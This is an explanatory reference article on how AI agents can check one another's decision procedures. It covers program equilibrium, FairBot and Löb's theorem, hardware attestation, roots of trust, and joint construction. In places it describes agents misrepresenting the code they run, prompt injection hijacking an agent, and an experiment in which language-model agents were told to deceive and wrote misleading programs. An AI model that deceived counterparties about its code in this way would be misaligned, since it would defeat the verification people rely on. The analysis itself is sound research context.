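# Where trust bottoms out when AI agents verify each other's decision procedures

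## What one agent must establish about another, and why checking needs a starting point

An AI agent is a program, usually with a large language model at its core, that takes actions such as placing orders, moving money or calling other software, often without a person approving each step. Agents with different owners increasingly deal with one another. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026), a preprint that promotes the trust protocol of the company MolTrust, cites a marketplace where 69,000 bots had made 165 million transactions worth $50 million in total, or about 30 cents each. Each side depends on what the other will do, and assurances are easy to give. One response is to examine the other agent's decision procedure, which is the program, including any neural network weights, prompts and tools, that turns the agent's inputs into its actions. The methods that researchers and companies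 have proposed for this all rely on assumptions they don't check, and those assumptions differ a good deal between methods.

The standard model of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents, A and B, simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, and they never meet again. Each cell in the table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
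| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one point more by defecting (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0), and the same holds for B. Two agents that reason separately therefore both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 2 by cooperating. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that many people think this outcome is inevitable between rational players. It can be avoided if the players can inspect each other. In 2004, Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player is a program that reads its opponent's source code before moving, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses the same setting. A program can then cooperate on the condition that the other program will cooperate too. Defecting loses its advantage because the opponent can detect it from the source code and defect in return.

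In those papers, the rules of the game give each agent access to its opponent's real source code. Outside the game, someone has to supply evidence of what that code is, and the evidence may be wrong. Suppose B has evidence that A cooperates with cooperators, and that the evidence is right with probability q. A is checking B as well, so B cannot expect to defect while A cooperates. If B refuses to cooperate, both defect and B gets 1. If B cooperates, it gets 2 when the evidence is right and 0 when A is an impostor, which is 2q on average. So B should cooperate when q is above one half. This threshold rises as the loss from being cheated grows. If being cheated gave B −8 instead of 0, q would have to exceed 0.9.

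### What a check has to establish

The single probability q covers several separate facts, and a method that settles one of them can leave the rest open.

B must first know which program A is showing, and whether that program is A's whole decision procedure. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity systems for agents, distinguishes the model (weights and architecture) from the agent (one deployment of it, with its own instructions, tools and credentials). Two deployments of the same weights are the same model but may behave quite differently, so B would learn rather little from a copy of A's weights alone. B would learn even less from a description of A. In Google's A2A protocol, for example, an agent's operator publishes an "Agent Card" listing its skills and address. The operator may sign the card, but no third party confirms its contents.

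Even if B has the whole program, it still needs to know what the program will do. A behaviour claim says that a particular program will act in a stated way, such as cooperating. B can perhaps verify such a claim by reading the program if it is ten lines of code, but not if it is a language model. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same weights can give different outputs on the same input, so verifying what an agent is does not guarantee what it will do. Random sampling is probably the smaller difficulty, since an operator can often switch it off. The larger one is that B cannot test every input the program might receive.

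B must also establish an execution claim, which says that a particular program, here the one A has shown, chooses the agent's actions. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of cryptographic tools for AI, observe that organisations fairly often say they run one program while outsiders suspect them of running another. They write the property a user wants as Output = Program(Input). This equation is slightly too weak for B, because A's machine could run the cooperative program faithfully, obtain the answer "cooperate", discard it and send "defect". The execution claim holds only if the move A sends is the program's output.

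Behaviour claims and execution claims can fail independently. B might know which program is choosing A's moves but be wrong about what that program does. Or B might have a valid proof that a program cooperates, when A isn't running that program. Most mechanisms now in use fully address neither claim. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that these mechanisms authenticate the "container" of an agent's identity, such as a token or a certificate, but don't verify its content (the weights, the instructions, and the intent behind the next action).

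Genuine evidence can also be about the wrong machine. Parno, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, describes malware that forwards a user's queries from her computer to one the attacker owns. The attacker's computer returns correctly signed evidence about itself, which the user mistakes for evidence about her own. B therefore has to establish that the program it has checked is the party at the other end of the connection. This is harder with agents than with people, because anyone who holds an agent's files can copy it. One agent identity can run as hundreds of simultaneous instances with the same credential. Otsuka and colleagues also cite an industry survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. A counterparty that sees only the shared key cannot tell which agent it is dealing with.

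Finally, A acts some time after B checks it, and A's operator could replace the program in between. B's belief about how the original program behaves may then be correct but no longer relevant. A related case is prompt injection, in which an attacker hijacks an agent mid-session by planting instructions in text the agent reads. The agent's credentials stay valid and its weights are still the right ones. If the planted text counts as an input, the program has not changed either, and B was wrong about how it behaves. The gap between check and action is short in a one-shot game, but in a long business relationship it opens again after every check.

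If each of these five facts independently had probability 0.9, all five would hold with probability 0.59, and at the payoffs in the table B should just barely cooperate. At 0.85 each, the probability falls to 0.44 and B should not cooperate. Real failures are surely correlated, since an attacker who controls a machine can cause several at once, so these figures only illustrate how quickly modest doubts accumulate.

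### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Most of the schemes rely on a few cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, so a hash can identify a file. Engineers call the hash of the code loaded on a machine a measurement.

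To create a digital signature, the owner of a pair of keys signs a message with the private key, which they keep secret. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true. A certificate is a signed statement by another party that a public key belongs to a particular person, company or device.

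Suppose B has studied a program, concluded that it cooperates, and recorded its hash. A's computer contains a security chip with its own signing key. B sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs a message containing that number and the hash of the software the computer has loaded, and returns it with a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. B verifies the certificate with the manufacturer's public key, then verifies the message with the chip's public key, which is in the certificate. The random number rules out a replay of an earlier, honest session, and the certificate rules out a key that A invented. If the hash in the message matches the one B recorded, B has evidence that A's computer loaded the program B studied.

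Instead of matching hashes, B could accept any code signed by a developer it trusts. *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the specification for such chips from the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium, describes both methods. To match hashes, B must know in advance which hashes are good. Checking the signer removes that requirement but makes B depend on the developer's judgement, including how promptly the developer revokes code found to be flawed. TCG expects that systems will often have to record both the hash and the signer.

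The example also involves many parts that B never mentioned. The chip has to keep its key secret, the start-up code has to hash the right files, and the operating system must not alter the program after loading it. These parts belong to the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. TCG adds that this base should be able to protect itself against everything outside it. Designers try to keep it small, since a flaw anywhere in it can undermine the claim. B can check some of it. For instance, the operating system's hash may be among those the chip signs. But B took the manufacturer's public key as given and, in doing so, assumed that the chip works correctly.

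### The regress, and where engineers stop it

B could try to check those as well by asking a laboratory to examine the chip, but it would then depend on the laboratory. B's own signature-checking software raises the same problem. It runs on a machine, and if someone has tampered with that machine, the software may report a match where there is none. A second machine could check the first, but then something would have to check the second.

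*Turtles All The Way Down*, by McCune, Perrig and colleagues, describes the same problem for a person who owns several devices. The devices can verify one another, but she has no reason to trust her phone more than her laptop, so whichever she picks as the checker needs checking too. Outside help does not obviously solve this. Her bank may examine her computer remotely and find malware, but if the bank reports the result on that computer's screen, the malware can display a clean result instead.

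Kroehl encounters the regress in a setting where no machine is under suspicion. Suppose a network's rule takes effect once enough independent parties have adopted it. Whoever counts those parties and judges their independence becomes a new trusted party. Kroehl calls this the oracle problem and proposes to make the count a calculation that anyone can repeat from public data. This removes the privileged counter, but each party still relies on the data and on the machine it uses to repeat the calculation.

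Philosophers know the general form of this difficulty as Agrippa's trilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on skepticism. If someone has to justify a belief, then justify the justification, and so on, the chain of answers must stop at something with no further support, return to something already used, or go on forever. B faces two such chains. The encyclopedia's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* discusses the principle that inferring one thing from another requires grounds for believing the evidence and grounds for believing that the evidence makes the conclusion probable. B needs grounds for thinking that the reported hash is genuine, and separate grounds for thinking that a program with that hash will cooperate. Some philosophers reject the second requirement as too demanding for ordinary beliefs, but B can hardly do without it,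 because B's payoff depends on A's move rather than its hash.

A few philosophers defend an endless chain of reasons, arguing that a person only needs to be able to give the next reason when asked. This is not much use to a machine, because each check takes time and B must finish them all before it moves. If the chain never ended, B would never reach a decision.

The circle is more tempting, since two agents that verify each other seem to form one. Coherentists in epistemology hold that beliefs can support one another as parts of a web. The usual objection is that beliefs can be consistent with one another and still have no connection to the facts. The objection also applies to computers. If one attacker controls both machines, each can certify the other and every check will pass. Parno describes a more practical circle. A user wants to consult the security chip in her computer to find out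 whether the computer has malware, but malware can interfere with the consultation, so she would have to remove any malware before she could rely on the answer.

The remaining option is an unchecked starting point. Engineers choose this option because it lets the procedure finish and lets them concentrate their effort on one component, which they can keep simple. They call this starting point a root of trust, meaning a component or assumption that a check relies on but does not check. One definition in *roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, is "A starting point that is implicitly trusted." The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) gives the reason for this trust, describing roots of trust as elements that "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable."

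A root that goes unchecked during B's exchange with A may still have been scrutinized thoroughly beforehand. Experts can evaluate the design, and a certificate can identify the manufacturer and the level of evaluation the chip passed. TCG relies on such measures, but acknowledges that trust in the components a platform starts from rests on the manufacturer's reputation. McCune and colleagues tried to reduce the starting point to a small USB device with a red and a green light, no secret keys, and software short enough to audit by hand. Its owner still could not verify it herself and would depend on certification by the manufacturer or a third party. The researchers thought there was no satisfactory answer to how that certification should work.

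Proposals for agents fall into four families, which place the starting point in different parts of the system. Program analysis examines the decision procedure itself, through mathematical proofs about its code or audits and tests of its behavior. Physical and hardware schemes rely on evidence from the machine. Either someone watches its construction or inspects it, or a chip signs a statement of what it has loaded. Cryptographic schemes attach a proof to an output showing that a given program produced it, and a recipient can usually verify the proof with much less computation than repeating the work would take. Reputation schemes collect reports of an agent's past dealings under a lasting identity, sometimes on a blockchain, a public log that many computers maintain jointly.

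## Proof-based handshakes: programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

Suppose each agent receives the source code that actually chooses the other's moves. The execution claim then holds by assumption, and B only has to work out whether A's program will cooperate. But A's move may depend on what B's program does, which may in turn depend on A's program. Researchers have found several programs that resolve this circularity and cooperate with each other, with little or no risk of cooperating when the other defects.

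### Program games and the copy test

In a program game, each player of an ordinary game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then moves. The players get the payoffs that the ordinary game assigns to those two moves. Tennenholtz (2004) defined a program equilibrium of such a game as a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for player 1 as U₁(π₁*, π₂*) ≥ U₁(π₁, π₂*) for every program π₁ available to player 1, where U₁ is player 1's payoff and the starred programs form the equilibrium. The condition for player 2 is the same with the roles exchanged.

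The simplest cooperative example goes back to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* calls it CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(opponent_code):
    if opponent_code == my_code: return COOPERATE
    return DEFECT
```

If both players submit CliqueBot, both get 2. If A switches to any other program, B's CliqueBot defects and A gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, with an outcome that rational players of the ordinary game cannot sustain.

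Now suppose A's programmer adds a comment, "version 2", which has no effect when the program runs. Each program finds that the two texts differ and defects, so both players get 1, although both programs follow the same rule. Caspar Oesterheld, who has written several papers on program equilibrium, gave more examples in a conversation with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Adding one space also makes both programs defect, as does rewriting "if equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" as "if different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Comparing hashes has the same weakness. The players could agree on a list of acceptable programs, but someone would have to decide in advance, outside the programs, what belongs on it.

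Looser tests of the text are easy to cheat. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words but defected.

Tennenholtz also worked out which payoffs a program equilibrium can produce. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates his theorem, which allows any payoffs that the players could reach with independently chosen strategies, provided each player gets at least what the others could hold it down to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, so some lopsided deals are possible. If A cooperates 60% of the time and B always does, A averages 2.4 and B averages 1.2, and B has no reason to deviate because the alternative is 1. Two programs that always defect are also still in equilibrium, so access to source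 code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A less fragile program would respond to what the opponent does rather than how its code looks. The obvious method, running the opponent's program and copying its move, fails if both programs use it, because each keeps simulating the other and neither finishes.

FairBot, from *Robust Cooperation*, instead looks for a proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. PA can express facts about programs because a program's text can be encoded as a number. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise it defects. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

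Two FairBots cooperate with each other, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This outcome is hard to predict. Each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so it seems that both might fail to find a proof and defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Andrew Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. All of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

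Write ⊢ P for "PA proves P". Write □P for the arithmetical statement that a proof of P exists, which is itself something PA can reason about. Löb's theorem is then:

If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove "if P is provable in PA, then P is true", then PA can prove P. So PA can prove this implication only for statements it can prove anyway, although one might expect it to do so for every statement.

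The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ, constructed so that PA proves ψ is equivalent to □ψ → P. Suppose PA proves ψ. Then it also proves □ψ → P and □ψ, which together give P. This argument can be formalized in PA, so ⊢ □ψ → □P. The theorem's hypothesis is ⊢ □P → P, so ⊢ □ψ → P. Since PA proves that □ψ → P is equivalent to ψ, it proves ψ. It therefore also proves □ψ, and hence P.

To apply this to two FairBots, let A stand for the statement "agent A cooperates with agent B", and B for "agent B cooperates with agent A". By the definition of FairBot, A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. The source code of the two programs is enough for PA to prove both equivalences, and the rest takes five lines:

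1. □B → A and □A → B, from the definitions.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), combining the two parts of line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), since a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 3 and 2.
5. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem with A ∧ B in place of P.

Because PA proves line 5, each FairBot's search finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. The two programs' source code doesn't have to match. They could be written in different programming languages and even use different proof systems, as long as those systems have enough in common to support the same argument.

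The result depends on which move needs the proof. Duclaux and colleagues study CupodBot, a program that presumes good faith and cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, as exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in the argument above shows. Duclaux and colleagues also settled the open problem of what happens when CupodBot meets a version of FairBot with an equal limit on proof length. Their proof system treats the two moves symmetrically, so exchanging them turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. FairBot requires proof of cooperation and never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

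### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, so it scores 2 when defecting would have scored 3. *Robust Cooperation* proposes PrudentBot to gain the extra point. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

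PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system for that second test. FairBot defects against DefectBot because its search finds no proof in PA of the false statement "DefectBot cooperates". Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that no such proof exists. This holds if PA is consistent (free of contradictions), but PA cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs the second test in PA+1, which adds the consistency of PA as an axiom. PrudentBot is then unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

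The table shows each row program's payoff against each column program when proof length is unlimited.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A program of this logical type must test its opponent against a third program if it is to cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot. Both provably cooperate with a program that provably cooperates with them, so a program that checks only how its opponent acts toward it cannot tell them apart and must cooperate with both or neither.

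It is debatable whether exploiting CooperateBot is desirable. *Robust Cooperation* defends it by pointing out that many things that aren't agents behave like CooperateBot, such as a cold virus that "chooses" not to make its host sicker, and nobody feels obliged to repay them. Oesterheld was less sure, telling Filan that if a strategic opponent has submitted a program that looks like CooperateBot, that program may be part of a larger scheme that punishes anyone who exploits it. No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of the code it reads.

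### Limited computation

FairBot and PrudentBot, as defined so far, search through infinitely many proofs, so no one could run them. Critch's paper replaces FairBot with FairBot(k), which considers only proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none.

The paper's main theorem is a version of Löb's theorem for such limits. Let □ₖP mean that P has a proof of at most k characters, and let p(k) be a statement that depends on the number k. If PA proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then PA also proves that p(k) holds for every k above some threshold. (The theorem also allows other limits in place of k, provided they grow fast enough.) If p(k) is "FairBot(k) cooperates with itself", the theorem implies mutual cooperation for all sufficiently large k. The search succeeds within its limit because one general proof of fixed length covers every k above the threshold. Applying that proof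 to a particular k adds little more than the characters needed to write k. A limit of a million characters takes only seven digits to write, so as k grows, the limit soon exceeds the length of the proof.

Critch also proves that two different programs can cooperate. If each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and each allows longer proofs for longer opponents, then both cooperate once their proof-length limits are large enough.

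The theorem shows that a threshold for "large enough" exists but does not give its value. Checking every possible string is also infeasible, since even an alphabet of ten symbols yields 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 characters. A better-designed program could try the Löb argument first. But Duclaux and colleagues, who studied a dozen such programs, found running the searches impractical and proved their results mathematically instead.

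They wrote those proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, which doesn't matter for correctness because the kernel checks the result. A reader still has to trust the kernel, ten definitions and a library of mathematical logic. Critch's paper relies on an assumption about how efficiently a proof system can verify its own proofs. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker version that is sufficient for the theorem, so FairBot's cooperation with itself no longer depends on the assumption.

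*Robust Cooperation* had said that, with the right parameters, all its theorems would carry over to programs with limited searches. This is harder to show for PrudentBot, because its second test requires a proof that another program's search fails. A search of length k may well fail even though no proof of that failure fits within k characters. Whether such short proofs exist is an open problem in logic. If they don't, a PrudentBot that uses the same limit for both tests defects against FairBot and against a copy of itself. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs in their main table and showed that the other nine depend on this problem.

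They also simulated populations drawn from eight programs, including FairBot(k), CooperateBot and DefectBot, in which the more successful programs became more common. Every starting population they sampled ended in full cooperation when they assumed that the short proofs don't exist, and 95.9% did when they assumed that the proofs do exist. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium, but these populations rarely reached it. It is hard to say how much this depends on the choice of programs, although three variations on the set gave similar results.

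### Running the other program instead of proving things about it

Proofs are practical only for programs that are easy to analyse. Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about the output of an opponent like a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Running the opponent is still possible if one can stop the infinite loop.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple way to prevent endless simulation. Its program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates immediately with some small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but each has probability ε of ending the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1, after (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average. The last program then cooperates, and every program above it copies that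 move. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

A smaller ε reduces the ε-grounded FairBot's possible loss to a defector but requires more simulations. A program that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. This is no better than the 2 it would get by cooperating as long as ε is at most one half. With ε = 0.05, the defector averages 1.1 and the ε-grounded FairBot 0.95, so the possible loss is small, and two ε-grounded FairBots need about 19 simulations to reach agreement.

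The method fails with three players because each program would have to simulate two others. At ε = 0.05, every simulation would start 1.9 new ones on average, so the total would grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes how deep the simulations go. Simulation can then sustain any payoffs that are strictly better for each player than the minimum in Tennenholtz's theorem. They also prove that simulation can't reach some of Tennenholtz's equilibria without this shared randomness. The players must therefore also assume that its source is reliable.

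Programs still have to work together when their designers choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) finds that four designs all cooperate with one another: FairBot, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot, and a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". When FairBot meets the ε-grounded FairBot, the ε-grounded program cooperates if FairBot does, either immediately or by copying FairBot. A proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, which would make the ε-grounded program cooperate too. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so both programs cooperate.

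PrudentBot needed a small change because the ε-grounded program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so a PrudentBot that required certain defection would reject it. Oesterheld's version accepts any opponent that defects against DefectBot with high enough probability. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four. The cooperation among the four is encouraging for designers who work independently, although all four designs come from a small group of researchers who build on each other's work, and CupodBot shows that a reasonable-looking rule can be left out of this mutual cooperation.

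### Language models as readers of code

Oesterheld himself questions which real programs one can prove things about. He and Filan treat the proofs partly as a metaphor for well-founded beliefs about another agent. A language model could supply such beliefs by reading the other program and predicting what it will do.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models can do this. They gave each model the source code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public software library, and asked it to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the programs to get the correct answers. To keep models from relying on helpful names, they also prepared one version of the code without comments or meaningful class names and another with every name replaced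 by a random string.

The best of the twelve models, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time on the original code, 88.0% with the class names masked and 84.2% with all names scrambled. The small changes suggest it was following the programs' logic. Weaker models depended heavily on the prompt. Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code rose from 40.2% to 79.7% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. The models generally found programs that used random choices harder to predict. Current models would probably score higher, since these date from 2025 or earlier. But nobody had written the 239 strategies to mislead a reader, as a dishonest counterparty would.

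In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match lasted ten meta-rounds, and in each meta-round the agents submitted Python programs that played ten rounds of the base game. Before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one. The programs could also read each other's code as they ran. Some agents had instructions to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The researchers ran each pairing ten times, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a grid game in which players can take their opponent's coins.

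A language model classified the strategies, and by its labels only the deceptive agents often wrote programs designed to mislead. These agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. The researchers then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could persist, while in the coin game the pure payoff maximizers took over.

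These results are limited evidence about proof-based handshakes. The experiment involved no formal proofs, and its Prisoner's Dilemma was repeated, so strategies such as tit for tat can sustain cooperation without reading any code. The agents seem to have discovered this. Their programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first meta-round and much less afterwards, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and relied on the history of play. The programs were also short scripts that the agents could replace after each meta-round. B can learn from A's script what A will do in the current meta-round, but not what A will submit next.

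Lin, Zhu and colleagues independently developed a similar method in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025). A language model reads the opponent's code and repeatedly improves its own program in response. They write policies as code because other agents can't understand a neural network's parameters. The method solved several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. Players have much less to gain from cheating in such tasks than in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so success there is weaker evidence about trust.

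### What the handshake takes for granted

FairBot's protection against exploitation depends on the soundness of its proof system, which the system cannot itself prove. This follows from Löb's theorem. If P is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, then □P → P means that PA does not prove 0 = 1, and so that PA is consistent. If PA could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that it is, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Soundness is a stronger property than consistency, so PA cannot prove its soundness either. PA+1 does prove that PA is consistent, but the same theorem applies to PA+1, PA+2 and so on. At some point the agent has to accept a system as sound without a proof from within that system, which makes soundness a root of trust.

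This is a good root of trust, because hardly any mathematician expects a contradiction in PA. For programs that always finish, consistency is sufficient. If such a program defects, a record of its computation amounts to a proof that it does, and a consistent system that includes PA cannot also prove that it cooperates. Idealized agents with unlimited searches need more than consistency. For example, a FairBot could use PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". By Gödel's theorem, that system is consistent if PA is. But this FairBot would cooperate with an agent that cooperates only if PA contains a contradiction, and would get 0. In practice, a bug in the proof checker is a much more likely cause of failure than a flaw in the axioms.

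The handshake also requires enough computation, but a shortage does limited damage. A FairBot that runs out of computation before finding a proof defects, so the players get 1 each instead of 2. The shortage never causes it to cooperate with a defector.

False source code does more harm. *Robust Cooperation* calls the perfectly reliable exchange of code the most notably artificial part of its setup. Suppose B runs FairBot, and the code A displays is genuine with probability p. If the code is fake, A defects. B then averages 2p with FairBot and would get 1 with a program that always defects, so the threshold of one half for imperfect evidence applies here too. At p = 0.4, FairBot averages 0.8, even if its proof about the displayed code is valid.

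For other payoffs, the threshold is (D − S)/(R − S), where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, D the payoff for mutual defection and S the payoff for cooperating alone. The threshold is one third for the payoffs that Oesterheld, Duclaux and colleagues, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner use, so one half is specific to the table in this reference. Errors in reading the code raise the threshold. If B relies on a language model whose judgement is right 88% of the time, and its errors are independent of whether the code is genuine, p must exceed 0.5/0.88, or about 0.57.

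So far p has been fixed, but A's operator can influence it. The operator gets 3 instead of 2 by displaying FairBot and running DefectBot. If B can't detect the switch, every operator has this incentive, so p falls towards zero and cooperation collapses. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both players can always change what their program does without changing what the opponent observes, the only stable outcomes in which each player settles on a single program are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection.

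An imperfect check can prevent this. Suppose B detects a false display with probability d, defects when it does, and never mistakes an honest display for a false one. An impostor gets 3 if undetected and 1 if detected, for an average of 3 − 2d. An honest agent gets 2, so honesty is the better strategy when d exceeds one half.

Duclaux and colleagues found similar thresholds in a model where each program receives a signal that gives only partial information about its opponent. They measured transparency from 0, where the signal reveals nothing about the opponent's program, to 1, where it identifies the program exactly. With signals about behaviour, programs that required a probability of 0.5 before cooperating could sustain full cooperation at a transparency of 0.14 or higher, while those that required 0.8 needed a transparency of at least 0.48. Programs that required certainty needed full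 transparency. The exact figures depend on the eight simple programs in the model, but they suggest that very cautious agents would need nearly perfect evidence about each other's code.

That evidence has to come from something other than a proof about the displayed code, such as a witness who saw A's machine being built or a chip inside the machine.

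## Watching the other agent being built, or testing its machine directly

If B watches a program being installed on a machine, B doesn't have to rely on A's account of what that machine runs. In the mailing-list post *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) used this idea to argue that AIs might prefer merging to trading. Two AIs would build a third that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical measures of how much each values an outcome), then give it all their information and assets. They would only have to check once, during construction, that the new AI has the agreed goals, whereas the owners of merged companies must keep supervising managers whose interests differ from theirs. Dai expected this check to be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

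### Building a successor together

Dai later called the necessary technology "secure joint construction." Its simplest use, which Dai credited to Tim Freeman, lets strangers prove their code to each other without merging. If A wants to prove that it runs a program S, A and B jointly monitor the construction of a new machine and both see S loaded onto it. A then transfers all its resources to the new machine and shuts down. B can prove its code the same way. If they want to merge, B instead transfers its resources to A's new machine and shuts down.

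Another participant in the online discussion asked for a rigorous model, such as a tournament that could be written in Python, with two small programs and no tricks that depend on comparing source code. Dai replied with a game in which each player sends a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct program it receives. The players then choose whether to transfer their resources. If a player does, the machine makes that player's moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Dai's equilibrium, both players submit the same program and transfer their resources. The program cooperates if everyone has done so and defects otherwise.

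With the payoffs used here, each player gets 2. If B submits a different program, or submits the agreed one but keeps its resources, the machine playing for A defects and B gets at most 1. A risks nothing by transferring first, since even if B backs out, A gets at least 1, which is what it would get without the service. The model doesn't quite satisfy the request, because the service has to compare the two programs and a stray space would produce two machines. This matters less than it did for CliqueBot, since the players can settle the exact text while they negotiate.

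Dai conjectured that agents can make the same agreements by merging as by knowing each other's source code. Agents that could read each other's code would probably all adopt the same decision algorithm, which would in effect make them a single distributed machine. Two other participants then worked out a proof for a simplified version of the merger game. In both games, the players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them, on average, at least the minimum in Tennenholtz's theorem.

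The proof needs both games to allow joint random choices. Suppose A and B want the same indivisible item and agree to toss a coin for it. A merged machine can toss the coin itself. Two separate programs can each contain a number, 0 or 1, and give the item to A if the sum is even and to B if it is odd. If A picks its number at random, the result is fair whatever B picks. Dai pointed out that the players must exchange programs simultaneously, because a player who saw the other's number first could choose the winner.

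The equivalence concerns which agreements the players could enforce, and they must still bargain over the terms. Dai said the goal was to eliminate courts rather than bargaining. But the construction service serves as a court in this model, and Dai acknowledged assuming that the technology exists.

### Objections to inspecting a running agent

Without such a service, B might try to find out what A's existing machine is running. It could attach a debugger, which reads a program's memory while it runs, and work out the program from that. It could also connect an oscilloscope to the processor, although this is hardly realistic for the hardware that runs current AI systems. Online discussions have raised several objections to the idea.

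If B inspects A's memory with a debugger, A's operator could intercept the connection and supply the memory contents of a different, cooperative program. B would also have to know that the processor it is inspecting is the one making A's decisions. A large agent may run on many machines at once, leaving no single machine to inspect. A defender of inspection replied that A could make itself easy to inspect by moving onto one disconnected processor and running code that is simple to analyse, and that B could decline to deal with A if it refused. This puts the burden on A, but a small version of A on one processor may reveal little about the full version that returns to work afterwards.

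The memory could also change after B reads it. One proposed remedy is for A to keep detailed logs, which B may examine at any time and compare with the agreed program and A's visible behaviour. The logs can show that A ran the agreed program but, as the person who proposed them acknowledged, not that A ran nothing else.

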